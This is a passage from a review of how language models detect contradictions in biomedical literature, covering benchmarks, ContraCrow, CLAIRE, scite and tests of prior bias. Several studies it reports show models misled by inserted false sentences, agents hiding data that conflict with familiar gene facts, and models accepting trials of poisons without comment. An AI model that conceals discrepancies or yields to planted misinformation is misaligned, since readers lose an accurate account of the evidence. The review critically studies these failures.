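| Class | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Both claims can be true without tension | 8,249 |
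| Contextual contradiction | A difference in conditions explains the apparent conflict | 2,280 |
| Underspecified apparent contradiction | The claims seem to conflict, but key details are missing | 1,856 |
| Unresolved scientific controversy | Studies on both sides keep disagreeing | 88 |
| Direct contradiction | The claims cannot both be true under the same conditions | 26 |
| Evidence insufficiency | The evidence is too weak to judge | 1 |

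For a contextual contradiction, the model also has to identify which of 13 "axes" explains the conflict. These are population, geography, time period, laboratory method, study design, dose, disease subtype, genetic background, clinical setting, sample type, outcome definition, organism strain, and an unknown factor.

No medical expert checked the full set of labels. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, labelled every test pair, and some of the training labels, including most of the "underspecified" ones, came from simple rules. Hossain and colleagues' guidelines also call for "contextual" rather than "direct" whenever the text gives a concrete difference, which partly explains why direct contradictions are so rare.

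In the original benchmark, 93.6% of the test pairs shared at least one abstract with the training set, so a model could do well by remembering abstracts, as with ManConCorpus. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark so that no article appeared in both sets, then retrained their own model, which is based on BiomedBERT. Its F1 on contextual contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401, which they attribute to the loss of the shared articles.

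Their other results cast doubt on that explanation. They never trained Mistral-7B on the benchmark, so it could not have memorised the training pairs, yet its score fell almost as far, from 0.502 to 0.389. The new test set may be harder. Contextual contradictions made up 27% of the old test pairs but about 18% of a large sample from the new test and development sets. A detector with an F1 of 0.50 on the old set would score around 0.40 at the lower rate with the same recall and false-positive rate. To isolate the effect of overlap, Hossain and colleagues would need to train the model with and without the shared articles and test both versions on the same pairs.

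They also had a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, relabel about 1,000 pairs. It agreed with Qwen on 64.4% of them. Much of that agreement would happen by chance, because both models usually answered "no conflict". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each model had given out its labels at random in the same proportions, here 55.7%:

κ = (0.644 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557) = 0.20

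A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.20 is weak. The comparison was unequal because Qwen saw the abstracts and Llama saw only the claims. But when Hossain and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 pairs with the same instructions, its new labels matched the earlier ones only 70% of the time (kappa 0.46). Because the labels are this unstable, even a model that judged every pair correctly would get a mediocre score against them.

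The models were poor at finding the main reason for a conflict. The trained model, tested on the old version, chose the right reason in 56.1% of cases, against 55.2% for always giving the most common answer. Hossain and colleagues also edited the pairs, changing the region, period, laboratory method, patients or outcome. Each change made the trained model switch its verdict on the same 115 of 2,500 pairs, so its verdicts hardly depended on the conditions.

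BioDivergence cannot yet show whether a model can tell direct contradictions from contextual ones, because the rebuilt test set contains no direct contradictions (the old one had seven). Hossain and colleagues also tested only small models, none above about 8 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### What larger models can do

Larger models rarely misread the direction of a clearly stated result. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Claude on abstracts of cancer trials. The models classified about 96–97% of the trials correctly. When the researchers reversed the outcome stated in the abstract, the models followed the altered text, so they were reading the result and not just recalling the trial.

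The task is harder when the evidence is more mixed. In *Bridging the Computational-Experimental Gap*, GPT-4.1 labelled abstracts on possible Alzheimer's drugs as positive, negative or neutral, and matched human experts on 82% of 50 sampled abstracts. It often labelled animal and cell studies neutral when the experts judged them positive. A reviewer relying on its labels could miss a conflict between a promising animal study and a failed trial, although many reviewers would regard that as a difference in conditions.

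The most relevant test of how a large model judges conditions is in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026). They gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim with some evidence for it, then added a new result. In three cases the new result was favourable but outside the claim's scope, and GPT-5.5 set it aside in all five runs of each case. One of these claims, for example, was about the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance after a first treatment, and the new result came from patients who had relapsed. In three other cases the new result went against the claim, and GPT-5.5 registered the conflict every time.

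That is encouraging, but six successes in six cases are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, and the researchers selected the cases for their clear contrasts. Repeating a case five times shows that the answer is stable but doesn't add new cases. One of the conflicts also looks like a difference in conditions, so both findings can be true. In the original evidence, older adults who took vitamin D with calcium had fewer falls, while in the opposing trial, people who took a single large dose of vitamin D each year had more. GPT-5.5 earned full marks for noticing the conflict, but Krishna and colleagues did not test whether it could attribute the conflict to the dose.

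GPT-5.5 did much worse at recognising when two papers report the same trial. In one case, the initial evidence was STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When Krishna and colleagues asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 correctly picked the paper on another trial, ARISE, all ten times. But when they asked it to weigh the evidence and added a later analysis of STRIVE, it counted that analysis as independent support in all five runs. It made the same mistake in every run of two other cases.

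This kind of double counting can distort a real disagreement. If one trial finds a benefit and produces three papers, and another finds no benefit and produces one, a model could report that three studies found a benefit and one did not. In two further cases, supplying trial identifiers and telling the model to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four runs in five to none. The much smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the mistake every time.

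GPT-5.5 did far worse in another test. *Contradiction recall ladder data*, a supplement to a 2026 preprint, covers 23 cases in which the evidence contradicted a proposed answer to a biomedical question. GPT-5.5 found four of them, and the best model, GLM-5.1, found five. A companion supplement, *Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis*, reports that GPT-5.5 called the evidence insufficient in 14 of the remaining cases and supportive in the other five. A user who sees "insufficient" might look for more studies without realizing that the existing ones contradict the proposed answer.

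The test itself caused part of the problem, because in seven of the 23 cases the text given to at least one model stopped before the contradictory part. In other cases the evidence was hedged, and the models treated cautious wording as a lack of evidence. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, used short passages that contained everything needed to judge the claim, which probably made the task easier, as excerpts did for contradictions within a single paper. Newer models can also have trouble deciding which findings are comparable. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was less reliable with laboratory reports than with the same constraints stated directly.

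### What abstracts leave out and where people disagree

DrugCon and BioDivergence both work from abstracts, which may omit the details needed to tell whether a contradiction is real. An abstract might give the patients' average age but not how ill they were, or the planned dose but not how many people stopped taking it. A model cannot identify a factor that the text never mentions. Full papers would reveal more of these differences, which would explain some apparent contradictions. They could also reveal new conflicts in results that the abstracts left out.

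The relabelling of BioDivergence suggests that context matters a lot. Qwen, given the abstracts, found one direct contradiction among roughly 1,000 pairs, while Llama, given only the claims, found 66. The missing context could explain the difference, because two claims can seem incompatible when their conditions are left out. But Llama may also label pairs as contradictions more readily than Qwen, and telling the two explanations apart would require running Llama with the abstracts.

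The benchmarks also differ in the reasons they record for conflicts between studies. Dosage was a factor in more than a third of DrugCon's pairs, but Qwen labeled it as a factor in only nine of BioDivergence's 12,500 pairs. It labeled outcome measures, DrugCon's most common factor, in 151. Some difference is natural because BioDivergence covers genetics and antibiotic resistance as well as drug trials. A gap this large suggests that the choice of labels and annotator also matters, and neither set of percentages can be safely generalized to the whole literature.

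Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. Alamri and Stevenson's two annotators agreed on 97% of their yes-or-no labels (a kappa of about 0.93), but they had only a narrow question to answer for each abstract. Most of their few disagreements concerned claims that gave no conclusive answer.

Agreement was much lower in the study with the 23 contradictions, where kappa was 0.53 even after the annotators calibrated their judgements. A second annotator, who knew that the cases were supposed to be contradictions, accepted only 13, calling six insufficient and four supportive. GPT-5.5's four correct answers were all among those 13, so its recall was 31% on the cases both annotators accepted, compared with 17% on the full set. In an earlier blind review of a sample, the same annotator had found none of its seven contradictions.

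## Can a model search a whole literature for contradictions?

In most tests so far, someone had already picked the claims for the model to compare. To search a whole literature, a model has to find the claims itself, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of papers.

### Billions of pairs

A set of n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 527,907 claims that Hossain and colleagues extracted for BioDivergence make about 139 billion pairs. A model that judged one pair a second would need about 4,400 years to judge them all. The researchers selected 50,000 pairs, or about one in 2.8 million.

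Most of the pairs rejected in the selection step concern unrelated subjects and don't need comparing. But if a contradiction is among them, the model never receives it, so the selection step limits recall however good the model is at judging pairs. The loss is hard to measure because contradictions would be so rare among the rejected pairs that a researcher might have to label a huge random sample to find any.

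Researchers usually select pairs of claims by similarity. Software converts each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *SparseCL* that comparing embeddings was at least 200 times faster than having a trained model read the two texts together.

However, similarity mostly reflects the topic. "Drug A prevents strokes" is close to both "drug A reduces the risk of stroke" and "drug A does not prevent strokes". If 50 papers support a finding and one disputes it, restatements of the finding could fill the shortlist and leave no room for the opposing claim.

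Xu and colleagues trained embeddings to differ sharply in a few numbers when two passages contradict each other. They tested the embeddings on passages for which GPT-4 had written three paraphrases and three contradictions each. Their best model raised a ranking score, which is 1 when all the contradictions come first, from 0.60 to 0.95. On real arguments from a debating website, the same model raised the score only from 0.73 to 0.80. GPT-4 probably contradicted many passages by changing a few details, but two research teams may report conflicting findings in quite different words.

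Another option is to sort claims by subject, as DrugCon does when it compares only trials of the same drug for the same disease. Sorting the BioDivergence claims into 1,000 equal topics would cut the 139 billion pairs to about 139 million. Sorting by subject works well for drugs, which have standard names, but it would miss a conflict between a drug trial and a laboratory study of how that type of drug works.

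### Losses multiply

Selection is only one of the steps at which a contradiction can disappear. Suppose a system finds each relevant paper 80% of the time, extracts each relevant claim 90% of the time and recognises a contradictory pair 75% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Every contradiction involves two papers and two claims, so the share that survives is:

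0.80² × 0.90² × 0.75 = 0.39

The system finds only about 39% of contradictions, although no single step fails more than a quarter of the time. If it judged every pair correctly, instead of 75% of them, it would still find only 52%. If the user starts with a paper they already have, the system has to find only one other paper. This raises the share of contradictions it finds from 39% to 49%, with the rate for judging pairs still at 75%.

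In practice, losses are unlikely to be independent. Studies with unwelcome results are often harder to find. If the system found the dissenting paper only half the time, the 39% would fall to 24%. Search tools can also miss papers behind paywalls, which is one reason *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) recommends searching with subscription access.

### How ContraCrow works

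The first large attempt at this kind of search was ContraCrow, which the research non-profit FutureHouse built in 2024. It takes one paper at a time and checks each of that paper's claims against the literature (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*).

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads the paper in passages of up to 5,000 characters and lists the claims. It then scores each claim out of 10 for quality and generality, and ContraCrow keeps those that score at least 8. A claim about "cells in cluster 1" should fail, because it makes no sense outside the paper.
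2. For each remaining claim, FutureHouse's search system, PaperQA2, runs keyword searches and splits the papers it finds into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance. PaperQA2 can then search again or follow citations to and from the relevant papers.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet considers up to 15 of the most relevant passages and chooses a verdict on an 11-point scale. The scale runs from 0, for explicit agreement, through 5, for a lack of evidence, to 10, for an explicit contradiction.
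4. ContraCrow flags the claim if the score is 8 or higher. A "nuanced contradiction" falls just below this threshold.

Because the search supplies the candidates, the work grows with the number of claims rather than the number of pairs. Skarlinski and colleagues put the cost of a PaperQA2 query at $1 to $3, so checking a paper with 35 claims would cost $35 to $105. At those prices, checking every claim in BioDivergence would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.6 million.

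This shortcut limits ContraCrow to what PaperQA2 finds. To test the search, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly. Biologists who had a PhD or were studying for one answered 67.7% correctly, with about a week and full use of the internet. PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and 85.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8% for the biologists.

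That was an impressive result for 2024, but a third of the questions still had no correct answer. PaperQA2 also skipped any paper whose full text it couldn't obtain, so it would miss contradictions in those papers.

### A test with equal numbers of true and false statements

Skarlinski and colleagues turned the LitQA2 questions into a test of contradiction detection called ContraDetect. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote half the questions as true statements, which the source paper supports, and half as false ones, which it contradicts. In their example, a question about the colour of grass becomes either "grass is green" or "grass is purple".

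ContraCrow's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.842, which means that in a random pair of one false and one true statement, it would give the false one a higher contradiction score about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. At a threshold of 8, its accuracy was 73%, its precision 88% and its false-positive rate 7%.

Its recall follows from these figures. ContraCrow correctly left 93% of the true statements unflagged. When half the statements are false, accuracy is the average of that share and recall:

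(recall + 0.93) / 2 = 0.73, so recall = 0.53

ContraCrow therefore missed nearly half of the contradictions, even though each false statement had at least one paper contradicting it. It did much better on 42 statements that the researchers wrote about questions nobody had studied, as far as they could tell. It answered "lack of evidence" for 98% of these.

### Why the results on real papers don't add up

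The team then ran ContraCrow on 93 biology papers chosen at random. It flagged about 218 of 3,180 claims (6.85%), or 2.34 per paper. Five experts checked 100 of the flags and agreed with 70%.

Experts endorsed seven in ten of ContraCrow's flags, which is hard to reconcile with the ContraDetect results. At the 7% false-positive rate from that test, ContraCrow would raise about 223 flags across the 3,180 claims even if nothing in the literature contradicted any of them. It raised slightly fewer than that, so judging by the test, its flags could all have been false.

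One explanation is that ContraCrow makes fewer mistakes on real claims. If 70% of the 218 flags were right, 65 were wrong, and the false-positive rate was about 2.3%. That is plausible if many of the claims were on questions that no other team had studied, because ContraCrow was good at recognising a lack of evidence. Some of its "false" flags on ContraDetect may also have been correct, because a statement that one paper supports can still conflict with another. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. ContraDetect had at most 124 true statements, so the 95% confidence interval for the 7% false-positive rate is roughly 4% to 13%, which is still above 2.3%.

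The experts may also have been too ready to agree. Each claim went to a single expert, who saw ContraCrow's reasoning and only the passages it had cited. If another passage showed that the two studies had used different cells or doses, the expert might never have seen it. ContraCrow had flagged all 100 claims, so an expert who simply trusted it would have agreed with every flag.

Skarlinski and colleagues had the same worry, so they ran a second test in which experts saw up to 15 passages for each claim but not ContraCrow's reasoning. ContraCrow had flagged 20 of the 30 claims in this test and given the other 10 a score of 4 or less. On average, the experts agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of claims and with one another on 75.5%. An expert who answered "contradiction" every time would have agreed with ContraCrow on about 67%.

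ContraCrow flagged 20 of the 30 claims as contradictions, and the experts agreed with it on 18 of the 30 (60%). If they had endorsed 70% of the flags, or 14, they would have agreed with it on only four of the ten unflagged claims. They would then have found contradictions in the other six, which seems unlikely for claims that ContraCrow had scored so low. If they instead found no contradictions among the ten, they endorsed only eight of the 20 flags, or 40%. The real figure was probably between 40% and 70%, but 30 claims are too few to estimate it more precisely.

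The choice between 40% and 70% makes a large difference to the results on the 93 papers:

| | If 70% of flags are right | If 40% of flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 153 | 87 |
| Wrong flags | 65 | 131 |
| Correct flags per paper | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Total contradictions, assuming 53% recall | about 290 | about 165 |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 4.3% |

A false-positive rate of 4.3% is just within ContraDetect's margin of error, so overly generous experts could explain most of the puzzle. However, the blinded experts may have missed real contradictions. They had no argument to guide them through the evidence, and one expert volunteered that it was the hardest task the team had set. ContraCrow's reasoning may have swayed some experts and helped others see a conflict they would otherwise have missed.

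Skarlinski and colleagues describe 1.64 as a lower bound on the number of contradictions per paper that people can confirm, but that bound depends on the 70% being right. They also report an F1 of 0.82 for the endorsement test, which is the score that 70% precision and perfect recall would give. The test couldn't measure recall because it included only flagged claims.

Raising the threshold above 8 wouldn't have reduced the share of false alarms, because experts endorsed 70% of the claims that scored 8 and 70% of those that scored 9 or 10. The researchers suspect that overconfidence was the main reason ContraCrow disagreed with the blinded experts.

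The flagged conflicts also differ in kind. In one, a 2010 study linked the protein LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, while a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. That could be a direct contradiction, although the patients may have differed. In another, the flagged claim was that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid inside human fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. Later studies found GBPs, the family it belongs to, in other parts of cells. This could be progress in the field, or a difference between cell types or family members.

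### Searching Wikipedia and software manuals

ContraCrow used models that are now more than two years old. Two later systems show how well newer methods search, though neither used scientific papers.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, which takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. Of 700 facts chosen at random, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, so at least 3.3% of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia.

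CLAIRE flagged claims about as often as ContraCrow (6.3% vs. 6.85%), but people confirmed only 52% of its flags. Nearly half the flags were wrong even though its false-positive rate was low (about 3%), because so few of the facts had a contradiction to find.

In a separate test of 478 facts, of which 41% were inconsistent, CLAIRE with GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.751. A simpler system that searched once and then judged all the evidence in a single step reached 0.730, so the extra searching helped only a little. The choice of model made a bigger difference on another set of facts, where CLAIRE's AUC was 0.809 with GPT-4o but 0.681 with o3-mini. Most of o3-mini's scores were close to 0 or 1, so they were little help in ranking the flags.

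Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing context. It confused people who shared a name, compared facts from different periods and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. Similar mistakes are easy to make with scientific papers. For example, confusion between gene names was one of the most common problems during the development of PaperQA2's article writer.

Flags can still be useful when many are wrong, provided people can check them quickly. Semnani and colleagues had eight experienced Wikipedia editors look for inconsistencies with and without CLAIRE. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it, even though they could use search engines and chatbots without it. Checking whether two clinical trials conflict would usually take longer than checking two dates, so the benefit for reviewers could be smaller.

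*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) measured how many contradictions models can find in a fixed collection of documents. With help from GPT-5.6, the researchers planted 20 contradictions in the documentation of each of 16 software projects. In one example, a page explains how to check whether a set contains an item, and an altered page says that this check always produces an error.

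In the harder version, each collection had 320 passages, which make about 51,000 pairs. A single agent running Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions, or about two of the 20. Eight agents found 57.5% when they could post short notes on their work and search each other's. A search returned only a few notes and favoured those that other agents had already built on, so the amount each agent had to read stayed manageable as the group grew.

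On an easier version of the task, eight agents running the small model Qwen3.5-9B found 23.1% of the contradictions with that ranking and 9.7% without it. Systems that sent every agent's work to all the other agents never found more than 7% with the same model, even with 128 agents.

These results probably overstate how well the agents would do in practice. Qi and colleagues did not penalise false reports, and they counted a contradiction as found if the agent reported the altered passage, even if it paired it with the wrong passage. The collections were also tiny compared with the literature of a scientific field, and conflicts in software manuals can't be explained by differences in patients or dose, as conflicts between medical studies can be.

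Even so, one agent's poor result suggests that finding contradictions is harder than judging whether given passages conflict. Kokkas and colleagues saw the same pattern within single papers, where models did far better when given only the relevant passages.

### Avoiding the pairs

A model can also record each paper's position on the same question and then compare the answers. For 10,000 papers, this takes 10,000 readings, whereas checking every pair would take about 50 million comparisons. But someone has to choose the question in advance, so the method can miss a dispute that nobody thought to ask about.

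*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes a related method for research on high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for superconductors. Physicists still disagree about how these materials work. The researchers used a language model to extract opinion scores from the literature, and the overall distribution of scores barely changed when they reworded the prompt or switched models. This stability is reassuring, but different models could misread the same papers in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't determine which theory is correct.

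Citation classifiers use comparisons that scientists have already made. When a paper cites earlier work, the citing sentence often mentions whether the new results agree with it. The commercial service scite uses machine learning to label these citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the earlier paper. It had labeled more than 6.4 million citations as contrasting by 2025, according to Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*. But this approach can find a conflict only if an author noticed it and wrote about it, so it misses disagreements between teams in different fields that never cite each other.

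An independent test of scite had poor results. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) looked up 324 citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews. Only 98 had a label in scite, and the researchers also classified those themselves.

| Label | scite | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

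Rife and colleagues, who work for scite's parent company and own shares in it, reply that the human reviewers and scite were measuring different things. The reviewers counted a citation as contrasting if it noted the retraction or raised concerns about the research, and as supporting if it did neither. Scite uses these labels only when a citation includes evidence or an argument for or against the earlier finding. For example, a sentence that calls the study linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited" counts as a mention in scite because it offers no new evidence against the study.

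The objection is fair, because a review that overlooks a retraction doesn't provide evidence for the retracted finding. Many of the 42 "supporting" labels would therefore be wrong by scite's definition, and the test can't measure how accurately scite applies its own rules. But someone who looked only at contrasting citations in that sample would have found none of the 17 warnings.

A contrasting citation may not be a contradiction. In one of scite's own examples, a study found no difference between groups in how the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded to angry faces, "in contrast to" several earlier studies of anxious adults. According to the same sentence, the earlier studies had not restricted people's awareness of the faces. That difference in method could explain the conflict, and a finding of "no difference" may mean only that the result was not statistically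 significant.

Citations may also become less informative as scientists use models to write papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements. People had written contrasting citations 19% of the time, while the models did so 10.7% to 17.2% of the time. When the original sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and was supporting in 12.5% to 31%.

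Liu and colleagues also counted citations of competing methods and of earlier systems that the new paper improved on, so many of these contrasting citations were probably not about conflicting findings. The models' input contained little more than the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap, so it often included no results on which to base a criticism. A researcher who gave the model the full draft might get critical citations more often.

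## Do models follow the papers or what they already expect?

Models learn something about most scientific subjects during training, so they often expect a particular answer to a question before they read any papers on it. When two papers disagree, that expectation can determine which one a model accepts. A model may reject a sound study because its result is surprising, or make the opposite mistake and accept a false result because it is in the prompt.

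### Twelve laboratories with flipped records

Zeevi and colleagues tested the pull of expectations by writing a logic puzzle and then disguising it as biology.

In the simplest version, laboratories A, B and C repeat some of one another's experiments under the same conditions, so any two that ran the same experiment should have found an effect in the same direction. But a copying accident has reversed every result in some laboratories' records, so increases appear as decreases and vice versa. The task is to work out which laboratories' records were reversed.

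A and B report the same direction on an experiment they share, so either both are flipped or neither is. The same goes for B and C. A and C report opposite directions, so exactly one of them is flipped. Let x be 0 for a laboratory with unchanged records and 1 for one with flipped records. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ:

x_A ⊕ x_B = 0  x_B ⊕ x_C = 0  x_A ⊕ x_C = 1

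If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, but the third equation requires them to differ. At least one comparison must be faulty, so the best answer is whichever satisfies the most comparisons.

| A, B, C | A matches B | B matches C | A differs from C | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 001 or 110 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 011 or 100 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
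| 010 or 101 | No | No | No | 0 |

Six of the eight possible answers tie for first place. Each answer also ties with its mirror image, because flipping every laboratory doesn't change which ones match.

To get a single best answer, Zeevi and colleagues used 12 laboratories and 22 comparisons, and told the models whether each of two laboratories was flipped, for a total of 24 constraints. Of the 4,096 possible answers, the best satisfied 23 constraints, the second best satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

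They then turned each comparison into two short laboratory reports, without indicating which reports described the same experiment. In one version, the answer that satisfied 22 constraints fitted textbook biology much better than the one that satisfied 23. For example, two laboratories both report that a molecule resembling viral RNA lowered the activity of the gene CXCL10. Biologists would expect a rise, so a model has a reason to mark both laboratories as flipped.

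Zeevi and colleagues made the neutral version by reversing both reports in selected pairs. Laboratories that had agreed still agreed, so the logic was the same, but neither of the two leading answers now fit textbook biology better than the other.

Each model attempted 48 puzzles in five forms. The table gives the share of puzzles for which each model found the best answer. For the last two columns, the models were given the reports that favour expected biology and were also asked to put the evidence into formal terms. For the last column, they were also told that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment.

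| Model | Bare constraints | Prose favouring expected biology | Neutral prose | Request to formalise | Request plus paired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% | 44% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% | 56% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% | 8% | 63% |

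Claude Opus 5 could do the logic, but when textbook biology conflicted with the logically correct answer, it gave the biologically expected answer in 34 of the 48 cases. With neutral prose, it gave that answer once.

GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. Its gain of 12.5 percentage points from neutral prose was not statistically significant, but the effect could still be fairly large (95% confidence interval −4 to 29 points). Claude Opus 5 gained 52 points. The gap between the two gains is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude was not the only model with this weakness, as GPT-5.6 Terra also gave the biologically expected answer 34 times, although it was worse at the bare logic too.

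The sentence about paired experiments raised Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, close to its score on bare constraints, even though it didn't reveal which reports formed a pair. Claude may have relied on textbook biology when it had not identified which reports to compare. Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they could not check this. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the sentence, but the request to formalise had already brought it close to its score on bare constraints.

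The comparison may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The model helped write the experiments and proposed the "expected" direction for each. Nobody independently validated those directions. A model might also match up descriptions more easily if it helped write them.

Zeevi and colleagues also caution that the answer fitting more constraints is not necessarily better science. The biologically expected answer agreed with the textbook direction in at least 15 more of the 44 reports than that answer did, or about seven more experiments. Someone who was 90% sure of each textbook direction, independently of the others, would put the odds against seven such surprises at about 5 million to one (9 to the power of 7). In real research, those odds could easily outweigh one more faulty comparison. Claude's answer, the expected one, was still wrong for the puzzle because it breaks two constraints and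 the prompt allowed for one inconsistent comparison.

### Ignoring the data

Models can also follow a plainly stated result that contradicts what they expect. In the study of cancer-trial abstracts described earlier, GPT-5.2 and other large models followed the text even when researchers reversed the stated outcome. They do worse when they have to work out the result from data.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents analysed biological datasets that researchers had altered to reverse the right answer. On ten tasks about genes, the agents followed the reversed data in only 58% of runs. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the agents followed it in 93%. With no data to analyse, the agents' accuracy fell from 87% with the real names to 27% with the codes, which is close to chance. The codes barely changed their accuracy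 on the original data. The agents could therefore do the analysis, and familiar gene names were the main reason they sometimes didn't follow the data.

Distrusting reversed data is sometimes reasonable. If a spreadsheet contradicts a well-established finding about a gene, a biologist might suspect that someone had swapped two labels. But the biologist would report the discrepancy, whereas an agent that gives only the familiar answer hides it. If the surprising dataset is sound, the reader never learns that the literature contains a conflict.

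Agents don't always accept what they are told, either. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gave five agents a false statement about how to tell electrons from muons, and all five rejected it after analysing the data. With only five agents, though, that result is compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 48%, and one agent later defended its own method with physics that its data contradicted. The false statement also came from the prompt, which may have made it easier to reject than an expectation from training.

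### Right and wrong documents

The opposite failure is to abandon a correct answer because a document contradicts it. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each of the 920 test cases paired two web pages that gave opposite answers, and the pages averaged 2,347 words. The correct answers came from experts who had consulted the scientific evidence.

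Each model answered with no document, the correct document, the incorrect document, and both documents in either order. The table shows accuracy for four of the eight models. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training.

| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
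| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The figures without a document are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases and a program that always said "no" would nearly match GPT-4o. The drop with incorrect documents is partly due to the instructions, which told the models to answer from the document, so a model that followed them would get the answer wrong.

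The last two columns are closer to a real review, where sources disagree and the model has to choose between them. GPT-4o scored 13 points lower when the incorrect page came first. Both prompts contained the same pages, so a search engine's ranking could change which side of a dispute a model accepts.

Across all 920 cases, Meditron3-8B switched from a right answer to a wrong one after being given an incorrect page in 23.5%, and kept a wrong answer despite being given the correct page in about 7%. Misleading pages therefore caused over three times as many errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that Meditron3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B fail more often by keeping their own answers than by being misled. Meditron3-8B did keep wrong answers at a higher rate (38.3% of the cases it started wrong) than it gave up right ones (31.9% of the cases it started right), but it started with far more right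 answers than wrong ones.

Newer models can be misled too. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions and tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some at two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Sentences that appeared to come from an authority, such as a clinical guideline, had the largest effect, changing 69.5% of previously correct answers. Those presented as a patient's belief changed 18.5%.

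Some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes. A panel of clinicians, medical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions with the false sentence added, and for about one in six they did not confirm that the original answer was still correct.

Average accuracy recovered to 70.5% when the prompt also included a true statement supporting the right answer, alongside false statements supporting each wrong one. Models still abandoned 18.7% of their previously correct answers, although the strongest commercial models abandoned fewer than 10%. A false source therefore seems to do more damage when it is the only source than when others disagree with it. If a search misses the sound studies, the prompt contains no evidence against the false one.

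### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how absurd the evidence could become before models flagged it. They took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each with the randomised trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment throughout with made-up words such as "blirbex", real treatments for other conditions, everyday objects such as a bowling ball, or poisons and illegal drugs such as mustard gas and heroin. This produced 809 altered questions.

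Results reported in January 2026 covered nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B. None refused to answer. Without the trials, the models often said the effect of a strange treatment was uncertain, but when given the trials, they mostly reached the same conclusions as for the real treatment. In up to 80% of responses about poisons, the model's reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong.

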